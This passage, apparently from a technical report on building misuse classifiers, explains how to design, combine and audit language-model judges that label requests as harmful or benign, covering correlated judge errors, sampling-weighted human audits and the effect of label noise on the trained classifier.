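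The same judges then assessed whether each of an AI system's responses was safe, helpful, culturally sensitive or a refusal, and whether it included an explanation or warnings. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two raters. On the safety of English responses in the violent group, the judges agreed 92% of the time and alpha was 0.60. For advice, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, no better than chance. Alpha was highest, at 0.90, on whether a response to a violent request was a refusal, which is usually clear from the text.

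Nobody labeled these items by hand, so the study cannot show which judge was most accurate. Some of the disagreement was about advice in regulated fields. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The other judges may have understood those responses equally well but applied a different rule.

### From policy to prompt

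A written policy can supply the missing rule, but category definitions alone rarely do. The policy for the Qwen3Guard family of guard models (Qwen, 2025) covers "guidance or advice for non-violent illegal activities like hacking". A judge given only this definition has no clear rule for labeling a student's question about a famous breach or a request to find the flaws in some code.

The policy therefore needs boundary cases with their labels. For hacking, it might label an explanation of a past breach and a review of the user's own code benign, and a working exploit for a named company's server harmful. It also has to include a label for cases where the user asks for that exploit and claims to have the company's permission. The human reviewers must follow the same policy as the judge, or the developer will count differences between two policies as judge errors.

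The next step is to draft several prompts from the policy. Trying different wordings of one design is at least as important as trying different designs. In Zhang's results, rewording a prompt while keeping its design changed the harmful rate by 10.8 points on average. The average difference was about 3 points between claim-by-claim and overall verdicts, and 1.5 points between expert and neutral framing. Weng and colleagues' results suggest also trying the exceptions in more than one place.

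The developer then runs every prompt on the same few hundred human-labeled requests, with enough harmful ones and enough benign ones on sensitive subjects, and counts misses and false flags separately. A set this small gives only rough rates. If a prompt flags 30% of 200 benign requests, the 95% confidence interval for its false-flag rate runs from about 24% to 36%.

Comparisons between prompts can be more precise than this, since only the requests on which the prompts disagree matter. Suppose prompt A falsely flags 20 benign requests that prompt B passes, and B falsely flags 5 that A passes. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur in about 1 in 250 comparisons.

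Picking the best of many prompts also favors those that scored well by chance. If 12 prompts each had an actual false-flag rate of 30% and their errors were unrelated, the lowest rate measured on 200 requests would typically be about 25%. In practice, a model makes similar errors under different prompts, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. The developer therefore needs new human-labeled requests to measure the chosen prompt's error rates.

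The developer can choose between prompts by converting each prompt's two error rates into expected counts at the real base rate, as in the comparison between the invented judge and its more lenient version.

### Majority votes and shared errors

Several judges can also label each request, with the majority deciding. Even three judges cost far less than crowd workers. Voting works well when the judges make unrelated mistakes. If three judges each have a false-flag rate f of 2%, the majority flags a benign request only when at least two of them do, which happens with probability

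3f²(1 − f) + f³ ≈ 0.12%

By the same formula, voting reduces a miss rate of 20% to 10.4%. But the hypothetical judge's errors are concentrated on sensitive subjects, where voting helps much less. The table shows the expected results for one judge and for three versions of a three-judge vote.

| | False flags, sensitive subjects | False flags, other subjects | Harmful requests caught | Precision |
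|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 15,000 | 4,900 | 4,000 | 16.7% |
| Unrelated errors, equally likely on all subjects | 59 | 1,119 | 4,480 | 79.2% |
| Unrelated errors, more likely on sensitive subjects | 10,800 | 76 | 4,480 | 29.2% |
| Shared errors on sensitive subjects, shared misses | 15,000 | 76 | 4,000 | 21.0% |

If each of three judges independently flags 30% of the benign requests on sensitive subjects, a majority vote still flags 21.6% of them. If all three misread the same sensitive requests, the vote removes none of the false flags on poisons or explosives, though it still removes almost all of those on recipes and homework. When each judge is wrong more than half the time, as some judges are on disguised requests, voting makes the labels worse even if the judges' errors are independent.

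Voting among several prompts for one model may add very little. If the prompts differ only in strictness, each prompt flags a subset of what the stricter ones flag, so the majority label is the label from the middle prompt.

Real judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation r between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

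effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli chose many sentences on which human annotators had disagreed, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for another panel, in which ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore helps somewhat, but neither model family nor prompt style fully explained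 which judges erred together. Neither study used requests to an AI system, where correlations could be higher or lower.

Voting can still produce usable labels. Qwen labeled training data for Qwen3Guard by combining votes from several of its own models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B, with a small human-labeled set as a guide. The combined labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on human-labeled validation data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of harmful items caught, so, like precision, it depends heavily on the base rate. The invented judge would have an F1 of 0.88 on an evenly split test set and 0.28 on its own traffic.

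### Estimating reliability from agreement

A simple majority vote gives a less accurate judge as much weight as a more accurate one. In 1979 Dawid and Skene introduced a way to estimate each judge's error rates without reference labels. The procedure starts with the majority labels as a first guess at the true labels and calculates each judge's miss rate and false-flag rate against them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each request is harmful, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

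This works because how often judges agree depends on how accurate they are. Two judges that are each right 90% of the time and err independently agree on 82% of requests (0.9² + 0.1²). With three judges, we can infer accuracy from agreement. If the judges are better than chance, err independently, and are each as accurate on harmful requests as on benign ones, then 82% agreement between every pair implies that each is right 90% of the time.

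A judge's estimated error rates determine how much its verdicts count. Suppose one judge falsely flags 2% of benign requests and misses 20% of harmful ones, while a second falsely flags 10% of benign requests and misses 10% of harmful ones. A flag from the first multiplies the odds of harm by 0.8/0.02 = 40, and a flag from the second multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9. At a base rate of 0.5%, a request that both judges flag has a 64% chance of being harmful. If only the first flags it, the chance is 2%.

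The method assumes that judges err independently given the true label. When they make the same mistake, it treats their agreement as evidence that they are right, so judges that all wrongly flag the same vulnerability reviews will appear reliable. In Kohli's tests, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Newer methods try to model the dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) allows for correlated verdicts, and *CARE* (2026) estimates hidden factors, such as a text's length or formality, that affect all the judges.

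Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each annotator's reliability while training the classifier. Their model treats each label as a mixture of the classifier's prediction and a random guess, and learns how much of each annotator's labeling is guesswork. They tested it on Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had marked as personal attacks or not. In one test, the classifier was 84.9% accurate when trained on majority labels, 91.6% when trained on labels from Dawid and Skene's method, and 93.5% when trained with REALM.

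These gains came from a pool that combined the most reliable workers with the least reliable. REALM gave no meaningful improvement on a dataset whose trained raters were about equally good, and a panel of leading language models may be closer to that case. REALM's reliability estimates are also weak when there are only two possible labels. In one such simulation, it estimated a reliability of 0.28 for an annotator that was right 90% of the time.

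A developer with human-labeled requests can measure each judge's error rates directly. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that a small labeled set was usually better used to calibrate the combined output of a whole panel than to pick its most accurate judges. Kohli's results suggest also checking whether the panel outperforms its best judge, because it may not.

### Keeping an "uncertain" label

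A developer can also use disagreement between judges to find requests whose labels should not be trusted yet. One judge with a strict prompt and a lenient prompt is enough. In the invented case, if the strict prompt flags everything that the lenient one does, the two disagree on 10,450 requests, of which 500 are harmful. If the developer marks these requests as uncertain, the "harmful" labels have the lenient prompt's precision of 26%, and the 500 harmful requests stay out of the "benign" examples. The remaining 9,950 false flags stay in the training set because both prompts produce them.

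Qwen3Guard has a third label of this kind, "controversial", which Qwen assigned in a later relabeling step to samples on which stricter and looser models disagreed. Users of the finished model can count that label as harmful or as benign. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of requests, the largest version's F1 was 0.69 when controversial requests counted as harmful and 0.83 when they counted as benign. On Aegis, it was 0.91 when they counted as harmful and 0.76 when they counted as benign. The two benchmarks evidently use different thresholds for harm, and training with only two labels would have tied the model to one of them.

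### Fixing the configuration

The developer has to save the exact prompt and the dated version of the model along with the measured error rates, because a provider can replace the model without changing its name. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that records the model version, the audit date, the number of repeat runs and the rule for extracting a verdict from the judge's output.

The extraction rule matters because some outputs contain no readable verdict. In Zhang's main experiment, 4.6% of outputs had none, and Weng and colleagues could use only 245 of 300 items for Gemini 3 Flash. On a million requests, a 4.6% failure rate would leave 46,000 without a label, nearly twice as many as the hypothetical judge flags. If these were all counted as harmful, they would far outnumber the real examples, and counting them as benign would hide any harmful requests among them. It is safer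 to run the judge again on those requests and set aside any that still have no verdict. If the judge fails more often on dangerous requests, harmful ones will be overrepresented in the group set aside, and a human should review a sample of that group.

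## Auditing judge labels against human review

A judge's error rates depend on its prompt, its policy and the traffic it labels, so a developer has to measure them on the requests it plans to use for training. Human reviewers can't read a million requests, but a properly chosen sample of a few thousand is enough to measure some of the errors well.

The simplest audit is a spot check of labels from the whole set. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardSet, more than 208,000 prompts for training a guard model. Two annotators reviewed the same 128 items; one agreed with all 128 labels and the other with 127. Even if those items were a random sample, agreement on all 128 is compatible with an error rate of up to 2.3%, or about 4,800 wrong labels in GuardSet.

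About half of GuardSet is harmful, so a sample of 128 items includes many harmful and many benign examples. The same check would be much less informative on ordinary traffic. If one request in 200 is harmful and the judge labels every request "benign", a random check of 128 requests would find no errors 53% of the time.

### Drawing the sample

The developer defines the slices before anyone reviews a request, because a person who looks at the results first will usually find some slice that looks bad by chance. The errors of other judges suggest starting with security questions and other sensitive subjects, requests written as fiction, and conversations that become harmful over several turns. A simple rule, such as a topic classifier or a language detector, then assigns every request in the pool to a slice, since the later calculations depend on the size of each one. The rule can be crude,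 because requests in the wrong slice make the slices harder to compare but don't bias the overall rates.

Next, the developer splits each slice by judge label and chooses how many requests to draw at random from each group. Without this split, a random sample of 5,000 requests from the hypothetical pool would contain only about 120 that the judge had flagged. Ignoring slices, the plan might look like this.

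| Judge label | Requests in the pool | Requests reviewed | Chance of being drawn | Requests each one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 23,900 | 1,000 | 4.2% | 23.9 |
| Benign | 976,100 | 4,000 | 0.41% | 244 |

When drawing the sample for human review, the developer has to record each request's chance of being drawn, because it is often impossible to reconstruct later. Every request also needs a nonzero chance of being drawn. If privacy rules keep human reviewers from seeing certain customers' traffic, the measured error rates do not cover that traffic.

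Dividing the sample into slices makes the estimate for each slice less precise. If a developer divides the 1,000 flagged reviews evenly among ten slices and finds that 17% of the flags in one slice are correct, the 95% interval for that rate is about 11% to 25%. It is better to define only the few slices where a high error rate would change what the developer does, and to sample those more heavily.

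The reviewers should not know what the judge decided. The developer can shuffle flagged and unflagged requests into one queue and remove the judge's verdict and reasoning. A reviewer who knows that the judge flagged a question about poisons has a reason to look for harm in it, and may adopt the judge's explanation if it is fluent.

Only about 171 of the 5,000 requests in this queue are harmful, so reviewers will read long runs of harmless ones and may start to skim. The developer can measure how often reviewers overlook harm by adding some requests whose labels are already settled.

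Two people then label each request independently, using the same written policy as the judge, and a third settles their disagreements. Double labeling matters most for the unflagged requests, where real misses are so rare that even a small rate of human error can produce more false misses than real ones. Suppose a lone reviewer marks one benign request in 200 as harmful. In the 4,000 unflagged requests, that reviewer would report about 20 false misses along with the 4 real ones, raising the judge's estimated miss rate from 20% to about 60%.

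If the three reviewers make unrelated mistakes at that rate, only about 0.3 false misses would remain in 4,000 requests. The third reviewer would need to read only about 40 extra requests to settle the disputes these mistakes cause. As with a panel of judges, a third opinion does not remove shared mistakes, which are likely if the policy is vague.

### Weighting the results back to the pool

In the hypothetical audit, the reviewers should find about 167 harmful requests among the 1,000 flagged ones and about 4 among the 4,000 unflagged ones. The judge's true miss rate is 20%, but the raw counts give a rate of only 2.3% (4 of 171 harmful requests). The raw rate is too low because the developer reviewed one in 24 flagged requests but only one in 244 unflagged ones.

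The correction is to count each reviewed request as many times as the number of requests it stands for:

estimated number of harmful requests = Σᵢ tᵢ / qᵢ

The sum runs over all reviewed requests. The reference label tᵢ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a benign one, and qᵢ is the chance that the request had of being drawn. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. For the miss rate, the developer divides the weighted count of harmful requests that the judge labeled benign by the weighted count of all harmful requests:

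miss rate ≈ (4 × 244) / (167 × 23.9 + 4 × 244) = 976 / 4,967 ≈ 20%

The other rates are calculated the same way. The 833 benign requests in the flagged sample represent about 19,900 false flags, and dividing that number by the estimated 995,000 benign requests in the pool gives a false-flag rate of 2.0%. To get the rates for one slice, the developer restricts the sums to that slice.

Some of these estimates have narrow intervals. With 167 harmful requests among 1,000 flagged ones, the 95% interval for the precision of the judge's "harmful" labels runs from about 14% to 19%. The interval for the false-flag rate is even narrower, from 1.9% to 2.1%, because the large majority of flagged requests are benign and the number of false flags must therefore be close to the number of flags.

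The developer can also reuse the reference labels if it changes the judge's prompt or model. It can run the new judge on the same 5,000 requests and calculate the new error rates with the original weights, as long as it did not use those requests to choose the new judge. Some training losses also take these error rates as an input, but the finished classifier still needs its own test.

### Why misses are harder to measure

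The estimated miss rate of 20% is based on only four misses found in the audit. The 95% interval for the average number of misses in an audit of this kind is 1.1 to 10.2. If the average were 1.1, one audit in 40 would find four or more misses, and if it were 10.2, one in 40 would find four or fewer. Multiplying the interval by 244 gives about 270 to 2,500 misses in the pool, so the judge's miss rate could be from about 6% to 39%.

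Within that range, the judge could be catching nearly every harmful request or labeling two in five as acceptable, and the classifier would be trained on those wrong labels. Reviewing more unflagged requests narrows the range slowly.

| Unflagged requests reviewed | Misses found, on average | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1% to 58% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 6% to 39% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 13% to 27% |
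| 94,000 | 96 | 17% to 23% |

These intervals treat the number of harmful requests the judge caught as known. Allowing for uncertainty in that number would widen them slightly.

The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many misses the reviewers find, rather than how many requests they read. The relative uncertainty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of misses found. Only one in a thousand unflagged requests is harmful, compared with 167 in a thousand flagged requests. If two people both reviewed the same 94,000 requests at a minute per request, they would need more than 3,000 hours in total.

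Shifting reviews between the groups doesn't help much either. If the developer moved half of the flagged group's reviews to the unflagged group, the expected number of misses found would rise only from 4.1 to 4.6.

### Sending reviewers to suspicious requests

A second scorer can make the search more efficient. The scorer can be a stricter prompt, another judge model, a small classifier trained on the first batch of labels, or a keyword list. It only has to rank the unflagged requests so that misses are more common near the top.

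Suppose the second scorer picks out 20,000 suspicious requests from the 976,100 that the judge labeled benign, and these contain 800 of the 1,000 misses. Misses make up 4% of the suspicious group and 0.02% of the remaining 956,100 requests. The developer splits the same 4,000 reviews equally between the two groups.

In the suspicious group, the reviewers find about 80 misses in 2,000 requests, so the whole group contains between 640 and 990 misses. This estimate is much better than one based on four requests.

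In the remaining group, they will most likely find none. But finding none in 2,000 requests does not mean that there are none in 956,100. If a share s of the group consists of misses, the chance of drawing 2,000 requests without finding one is

(1 − s)²⁰⁰⁰

This chance stays above 5% until s reaches 0.15%, or about 1,430 of the 956,100. The audit therefore cannot rule out 1,430 further misses there, although the true number is 200.

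The judge's miss rate is now at least about 14%, because the suspicious group alone contains at least 640 misses. It could still be as high as 36%, if the suspicious group has 800 misses and the rest has 1,430. Compared with the purely random sample of 4,000, using the second scorer raises the bottom of the range from 6% to 14% but barely lowers the top.

Only more random review of the remaining group can lower the top of the range. If the developer reviewed 10,000 of those requests, it would probably find about two misses. The upper limit on misses in the group would then fall to about 600, and the highest plausible miss rate would be about 26%. This takes 12,000 reviews in all, while a purely random sample would need about 20,000 for the same upper limit.

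The weighting formula still applies when a request's chance of being drawn depends on the second scorer, but the estimates vary widely between audits. Each reviewed request in the remaining group represents 478 requests. If the reviewers find no miss there, the estimated miss rate is about 17%. A single miss raises the estimate to 24%, and about a third of audits this size would find at least one. The estimates are right on average, but a developer usually runs only one audit, so it needs to look at the whole interval.

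The remaining group is worth reviewing, even though reviewers will read thousands of harmless requests there and find almost no harmful ones. Without that group, the measured miss rate is accurate only if the second scorer found nearly every harmful request, but language models share many of their errors. If the judge and the second scorer both pass harmful requests written as fiction, those requests will all be in the remaining group, and reviewers who skip it won't see them.

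### Samples chosen because judges disagree

Reviewers who check the requests on which judges disagree will correct many errors per hour, but the error rate in that sample is not the judge's error rate across all requests.

Judges' accuracy on a sample made up entirely of their disagreements can't be used to distinguish a good pair of judges from a poor one. With two possible labels, exactly one judge is right in each disagreement, so their accuracies on the sample must add up to 100%. If two judges err independently and are each right 95% of the time, they disagree on 9.5% of requests, and each is right on about half of those. If they are each right only 70% of the time, they disagree on 42% of requests, but each is still right on about half of those.

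This problem partly affects an audit of jailbreak judges in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026). Three judges labeled 720 AI responses by whether the jailbreak succeeded. Two of the researchers then labeled 240 responses as safe, ambiguous or harmful, and reconciled the 47 on which they differed. Of the 132 responses that ended with a clear label, GPT-4o matched the human label on 103, Llama Guard on 102, and a judge built for the HarmBench benchmark on 88.

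Park and colleagues deliberately included extra cases on which the judges disagreed, so GPT-4o's result of 78% does not mean that it mislabels 22% of responses. They warn against treating the proportions of labels in their sample as estimates for the whole set.

GPT-4o and Llama Guard agreed on 87.8% of the 720 responses. If GPT-4o was right on 95% of the agreements and half of the disagreements, its overall accuracy was about 90%. If it was right on only 80% of the agreements and half of the disagreements, its accuracy was about 76%. Determining its actual accuracy would require reviewing a random sample of the agreements, or having a record of how likely each of the 240 items was to be selected, so that the results could be weighted to represent the full set.

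The audit is more useful for comparing judges, because any difference in accuracy between two judges comes from the cases on which they disagree. It suggests that GPT-4o and Llama Guard were about equally accurate on clear cases and that the HarmBench judge was less accurate. The judges were labeling responses, so the ranking could differ for requests.

### How reliable the human labels are

The analysis so far assumes that the reference labels are correct. McKenzie and colleagues published a rare comparison of how often people agree with a model and how often they agree with each other. They used GPT-4o to label conversations as high-stakes or low-stakes, a broader distinction than harmful or benign. The paper's main contributors then labeled 20 randomly chosen items from each of six datasets, with two people per item. They agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of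 the time.

At first sight, GPT-4o seems more reliable than the people checking it, and the two figures do fit that explanation. If GPT-4o were always right and each person were independently right 87% of the time, two people would agree on

0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 77%

of the items, almost exactly as observed.

But the sample is too small to establish this. The 95% intervals run from 78% to 95% for agreement with GPT-4o and from 64% to 92% for agreement between people, so people could in fact agree with each other more often than with GPT-4o. If the true rate of agreement with GPT-4o were only 78%, GPT-4o's error rate would be about 12% under the same assumptions. The calculation also assumes that people and GPT-4o make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to misread the same conversations, both have higher error rates than their agreement suggests.

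Both figures are probably also too high for ordinary traffic. McKenzie and colleagues had already discarded conversations that GPT-4o rated in the middle of the scale or with low confidence, as they did for their training data, so people checked only the cases that were clear by GPT-4o's ratings.

Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful behavior. People agreed with GPT-4o on 75.0% of its items and with each other on 58.3%. According to the paper, many of these prompts require cultural background knowledge. To audit data like this, a developer needs reviewers who know the language and the culture, and adding reviewers without that knowledge would help little.

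Indirect phrasing causes a similar problem. In *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov, et al., 2026), three annotators labeled the results of nine kinds of attack on AI systems. They were unanimous on 87.7% of the items on average, but on only 64% of those from Puzzler, an attack that hints at its harmful aim without stating it. Judges also miss many indirect requests, so human labels are least reliable on some of the slices where an audit matters most. If the settled human labels for a slice are wrong 10% of the time, even a perfect judge will appear to make errors on 10% of it.

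Some requests have no right answer under the policy as written. Of the 240 responses that Park and colleagues reviewed, 108 were labeled ambiguous even after the two raters discussed their disagreements. The proportion is inflated because their sample favored difficult cases, but it shows why reviewers need a third option. If they have to choose between "harmful" and "benign", the developer cannot distinguish the judge's mistakes from gaps in the policy.

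A developer can calculate the error rates twice, counting the unclear requests first as benign and then as harmful. Suppose that the hypothetical audit leaves 60 flagged and 8 unflagged requests unclear, in addition to the 167 flagged and 4 unflagged requests that are clearly harmful. Counting the unclear requests as harmful raises the precision of the "harmful" labels from 16.7% to 22.7% and the miss rate from 20% to 35%. The 8 unflagged requests have a large effect on the miss rate because each represents 244 requests. If the two results would lead to different decisions, the policy needs a rule for these cases.

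### Reviewing only one side of a disagreement

Audits of published benchmarks often begin with items where a model's output differs from the existing label. Suleymanov and colleagues built CourtGuard, a system in which two language-model agents generate arguments about whether a response violates passages from a written policy and a third gives the verdict. They ran it on 1,785 items from eight benchmarks and reviewed cases where its verdict contradicted the benchmark's label. They reversed a label only if all three human auditors agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. They reversed 22 of 150 labels from BeaverTails (14.7%) and 39 of 270 from ToxicChat (14.4%).

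Many of these reversals seem right. BeaverTails had given unsafe labels to a description of foxglove that mentioned its toxicity and to an answer about what forensic investigators look for. Others are more doubtful. In one HarmBench item, a user asked how to find chop shops, where thieves dismantle stolen cars, and the AI system suggested contacting the Los Angeles police and asking at junkyards. The audit changed the item's label from safe to unsafe. The auditors could see CourtGuard's argument, and without it they might have decided some cases differently.

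The 14% figure is also not the original annotators' error rate, because Suleymanov and colleagues attribute many of the reversals to differences in what each benchmark was labeling. ToxicChat's labels cover toxic language and attempts to jailbreak the system, so a harmful prompt with an empty reply could be labeled harmful in ToxicChat but safe by CourtGuard, which judges the reply. Some BeaverTails items were hard to label, since its own annotators agreed on only 82% of the safety labels.

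The larger problem is that the auditors reviewed only disagreements, so they never saw the wrong labels on which CourtGuard and the benchmark agreed. One version of CourtGuard, running on the model gpt-oss-20b, agreed with 1,527 of the 1,785 original labels. If 5% of those shared labels were wrong, about 76 errors would remain in the corrected benchmark. The true share could be much smaller or larger, and auditors can't estimate it without reviewing some of the labels that matched.

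Requiring unanimity also biases the audit toward too few reversals, because one dissenting auditor was enough to keep a label that the other two considered wrong. Showing the auditors CourtGuard's reasoning biases it toward too many. The 14% could therefore be above or below the true share of wrong labels.

The design also favors the system that selects the cases, since every reversal turns one of its apparent errors into a correct answer. After the audit, the accuracy of the same version of CourtGuard rose from 85.5% to 90.7%. The accuracy of Llama Guard 4, which had no part in choosing the cases, rose from 75.5% to 78.4%. This second increase is some evidence that the new labels are better than the old ones, although two language models can also agree on a wrong answer. The corrected labels are a poor basis for deciding which of the two systems is more accurate.

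A developer who audits training labels this way would have the same problem. If the reviewers in the hypothetical case read only the flagged requests, they could correct all 19,900 false flags but none of the 1,000 misses, and they would measure the judge's miss rate as zero.

The remedy is to also review a random sample of the cases where the model and the existing label agree. If blind reviewers had checked a random 300 of the 1,527 agreements in the CourtGuard audit and found no errors, at most about 1% of the agreements, or roughly 15 labels, could have been wrong.

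## Deciding whether the errors will harm the classifier

Training fits a classifier to many thousands of labels at once, so the judge's scattered mistakes largely cancel out, but the classifier learns the mistakes that follow a pattern. Before paying for better labels, a developer needs to know which kind of mistake the judge is making.

### What uniform errors do to the scores

Suppose a classifier cannot tell a group of requests apart, and the judge labeled a share q of them harmful. The classifier has to give all of them the same score s, and their average contribution to the cross-entropy loss is

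−q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s)

This is smallest when s = q. With enough data, the score therefore approaches the probability that the judge labels such a request harmful, which can differ from the probability that the request is harmful.

Under class-conditional noise, a simple formula connects the two. A "harmful" label arises either from a harmful request that the judge catches or from a benign one that it falsely flags. For a request with a true probability p of being harmful,

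probability of a "harmful" label = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − f − m)p

For the invented judge, this is 0.02 + 0.78p. A certainly benign request gets a score of 0.02, a certainly harmful one gets 0.80, and one with an even chance of being harmful gets 0.41.

The formula always rises with p, so the scores keep requests in the right order. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved that, with this kind of noise, the scores with the best AUC on noisy labels also have the best AUC on correct ones. AUC is the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random benign one. Only the threshold has to change. To flag every request that is more likely harmful than not, the developer sets it at (1 − m + f)/2, or 0.41, instead of 0.5.

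The AUC itself looks much worse when the developer measures it against the judge's labels. If a is the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong and b is the share of "benign" labels that are wrong, then

AUC on judge labels = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2

In the hypothetical case, a is 83.3% and b is 0.1%. A classifier that ranked every harmful request above every benign one would have an AUC of only 0.58 on the judge's labels, so a low AUC on those labels is not evidence that the errors have damaged the classifier.

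Training still needs more data when the errors are uniform. Suppose 1% of the requests in one group are harmful and 0.5% in another. The judge will flag 2.78% of the first group and 2.39% of the second. Detecting the difference between the groups takes five to six times as many requests as it would with correct labels.

The proof also assumes a classifier flexible enough to fit the noisy probabilities, and a linear probe may not be. Long and Servedio showed in 2008 that, under a family of common losses, uniform random label flips can make a linear classifier do no better than guessing (cited in Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016, *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*). Their result relies on specially constructed data, so it doesn't predict that a probe will fail, but it is a reason to test one.

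### When the errors follow a subject or a style

When noise depends on the request, the same formula holds for each request, with that request's own miss and false-flag rates. The invented judge flags 30% of benign requests on sensitive subjects, so the classifier learns to score them at 0.30. Under uniform errors, a request would get that score if its true probability of harm were 0.36, since 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.36 ≈ 0.30. A student's question about a famous breach would therefore rank above an everyday request with a 25% chance of being harmful.

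In the 2016 paper, Menon and colleagues worked out when such errors leave the ranking unchanged. The error rates must depend only on how likely the request is to be harmful, and must be highest for borderline requests. The miss rate minus the false-flag rate must not rise as harm becomes more likely. They tested a version of this on images of the handwritten digits 6 and 7, flipping labels most often near the boundary between the two. A linear classifier was still 98.7% accurate when 16% of its training labels were wrong, and 82.6% when 39% were wrong.

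Real judges break the first of these conditions, although a judge that erred only on hard cases might meet them. The invented judge flags harmless questions about famous breaches nearly 60 times as often as equally harmless questions about bread.

The damage depends on how the judge's errors are distributed within the sensitive group. If the judge mislabels a random 30% of the group's 50,000 benign requests, the classifier gives all 50,000 a score of 0.30. A threshold of 0.41 then passes all of them, including the 15,000 that the judge mislabeled.

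Suppose instead that 10,000 of these requests ask for a security review of the user's own code. The judge flags 9,000 of those and 6,000 of the other 40,000. Suppose also that 800 of the 5,000 harmful requests are written as fiction, and the judge misses 640 of them. The overall error rates are still 2% and 20%.

| Requests | Number | Labeled "harmful" | Score the classifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
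| Benign, everyday subjects | 945,000 | 4,900 | 0.005 |
| Benign, other sensitive subjects | 40,000 | 6,000 | 0.15 |
| Benign, code reviews | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.90 |
| Harmful, written as fiction | 800 | 160 | 0.20 |
| Harmful, other | 4,200 | 3,840 | 0.91 |

A classifier that could tell these five groups apart, with a threshold of 0.41, would correct all the judge's errors on everyday and other sensitive subjects and catch the 360 plainly harmful requests that the judge missed. But it would wrongly flag every code review, including the 1,000 that the judge correctly passed, and miss every fictional request, including the 160 that the judge caught. Overall, it would still do better than the judge, with false flags falling from 19,900 to 10,000 and misses from 1,000 to 800.

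No threshold can fix this, because any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fiction also flags the code reviews. Labeling ten million more requests with the same judge would only make the classifier's estimates of 0.90 and 0.20 more precise.

### Experiments with wrong labels

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured how different labeling errors affect a classifier by changing the labels on purpose. They trained Laya, a text classifier with about 395 million parameters, on 2,818 short messages and tested it on 1,065 others. Most of the tasks were routing decisions, such as which department should handle a support ticket. In some runs, they replaced labels with a random wrong answer. In another run, they used the wrong answer that models trained on the original labels most often confused with the right one. They also used the same labels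 to train a much simpler linear classifier based on counts of words and character sequences.

| Labels changed | Laya's accuracy | Accuracy of the word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 10%, random wrong answer | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20%, random wrong answer | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 40%, random wrong answer | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 20%, easily confused answer | 79.4% | 75.8% |

For Laya, changing 10% of the labels at random had no detectable effect on performance, though the 95% interval includes a loss of up to 1.7 points. Randomly changing 20% lowered performance by 3.4 points, and randomly changing 40% lowered it by 8.7 points. Changing 20% to an answer easily confused with the original lowered it by 7.4 points, more than twice the loss from random changes at the same rate.

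The 7.4-point loss is probably the better guide for misuse labels, even when the errors are random. In a task with 12 possible answers, 20% random noise leaves the right answer with 80% of the labels and each wrong answer with less than 2%. If all the errors go to one wrong answer, that answer gets 20%. A harmful-or-benign label has only one wrong answer, so every error goes there. Khan and Misri note that their experiment does not separate the effect of concentrating errors on one wrong answer from the effect of choosing an answer that is easily confused with the right one.

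They also estimated how many correct labels would have given the same accuracy. The estimate was about 1,100 for the 2,818 labels with 20% random errors, and about 455 for those with easily confused errors. They consider only the order of magnitude reliable.

These results come from a single run at each noise level. One language model wrote all of the messages, and the test messages came from the same source as the training ones. Misuse data is also far less balanced than the data in this experiment. In the hypothetical example, 83% of the judge's "harmful" labels are wrong, even though it mislabels only 2.1% of requests, a rate that looks harmless next to those in the table. The experiment also assigned easily confused answers to randomly selected messages, so it did not test a judge that consistently mislabels one kind of request, such as one that flags nearly every code review.

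In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested how a real judge's errors affect a trained classifier. Their dataset, TRIVIA+, contains language-model answers that people labeled by whether the supplied documents supported them. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to detect unsupported answers, using human labels, a judge's labels or human labels with 15% flipped at random, and always tested it on human labels. Its accuracy was 72.7% with the human labels, 70.1% with the judge's and 73.2% with the random flips. The F1 scores, in the same order, were 0.663, 0.643 and 0.631.

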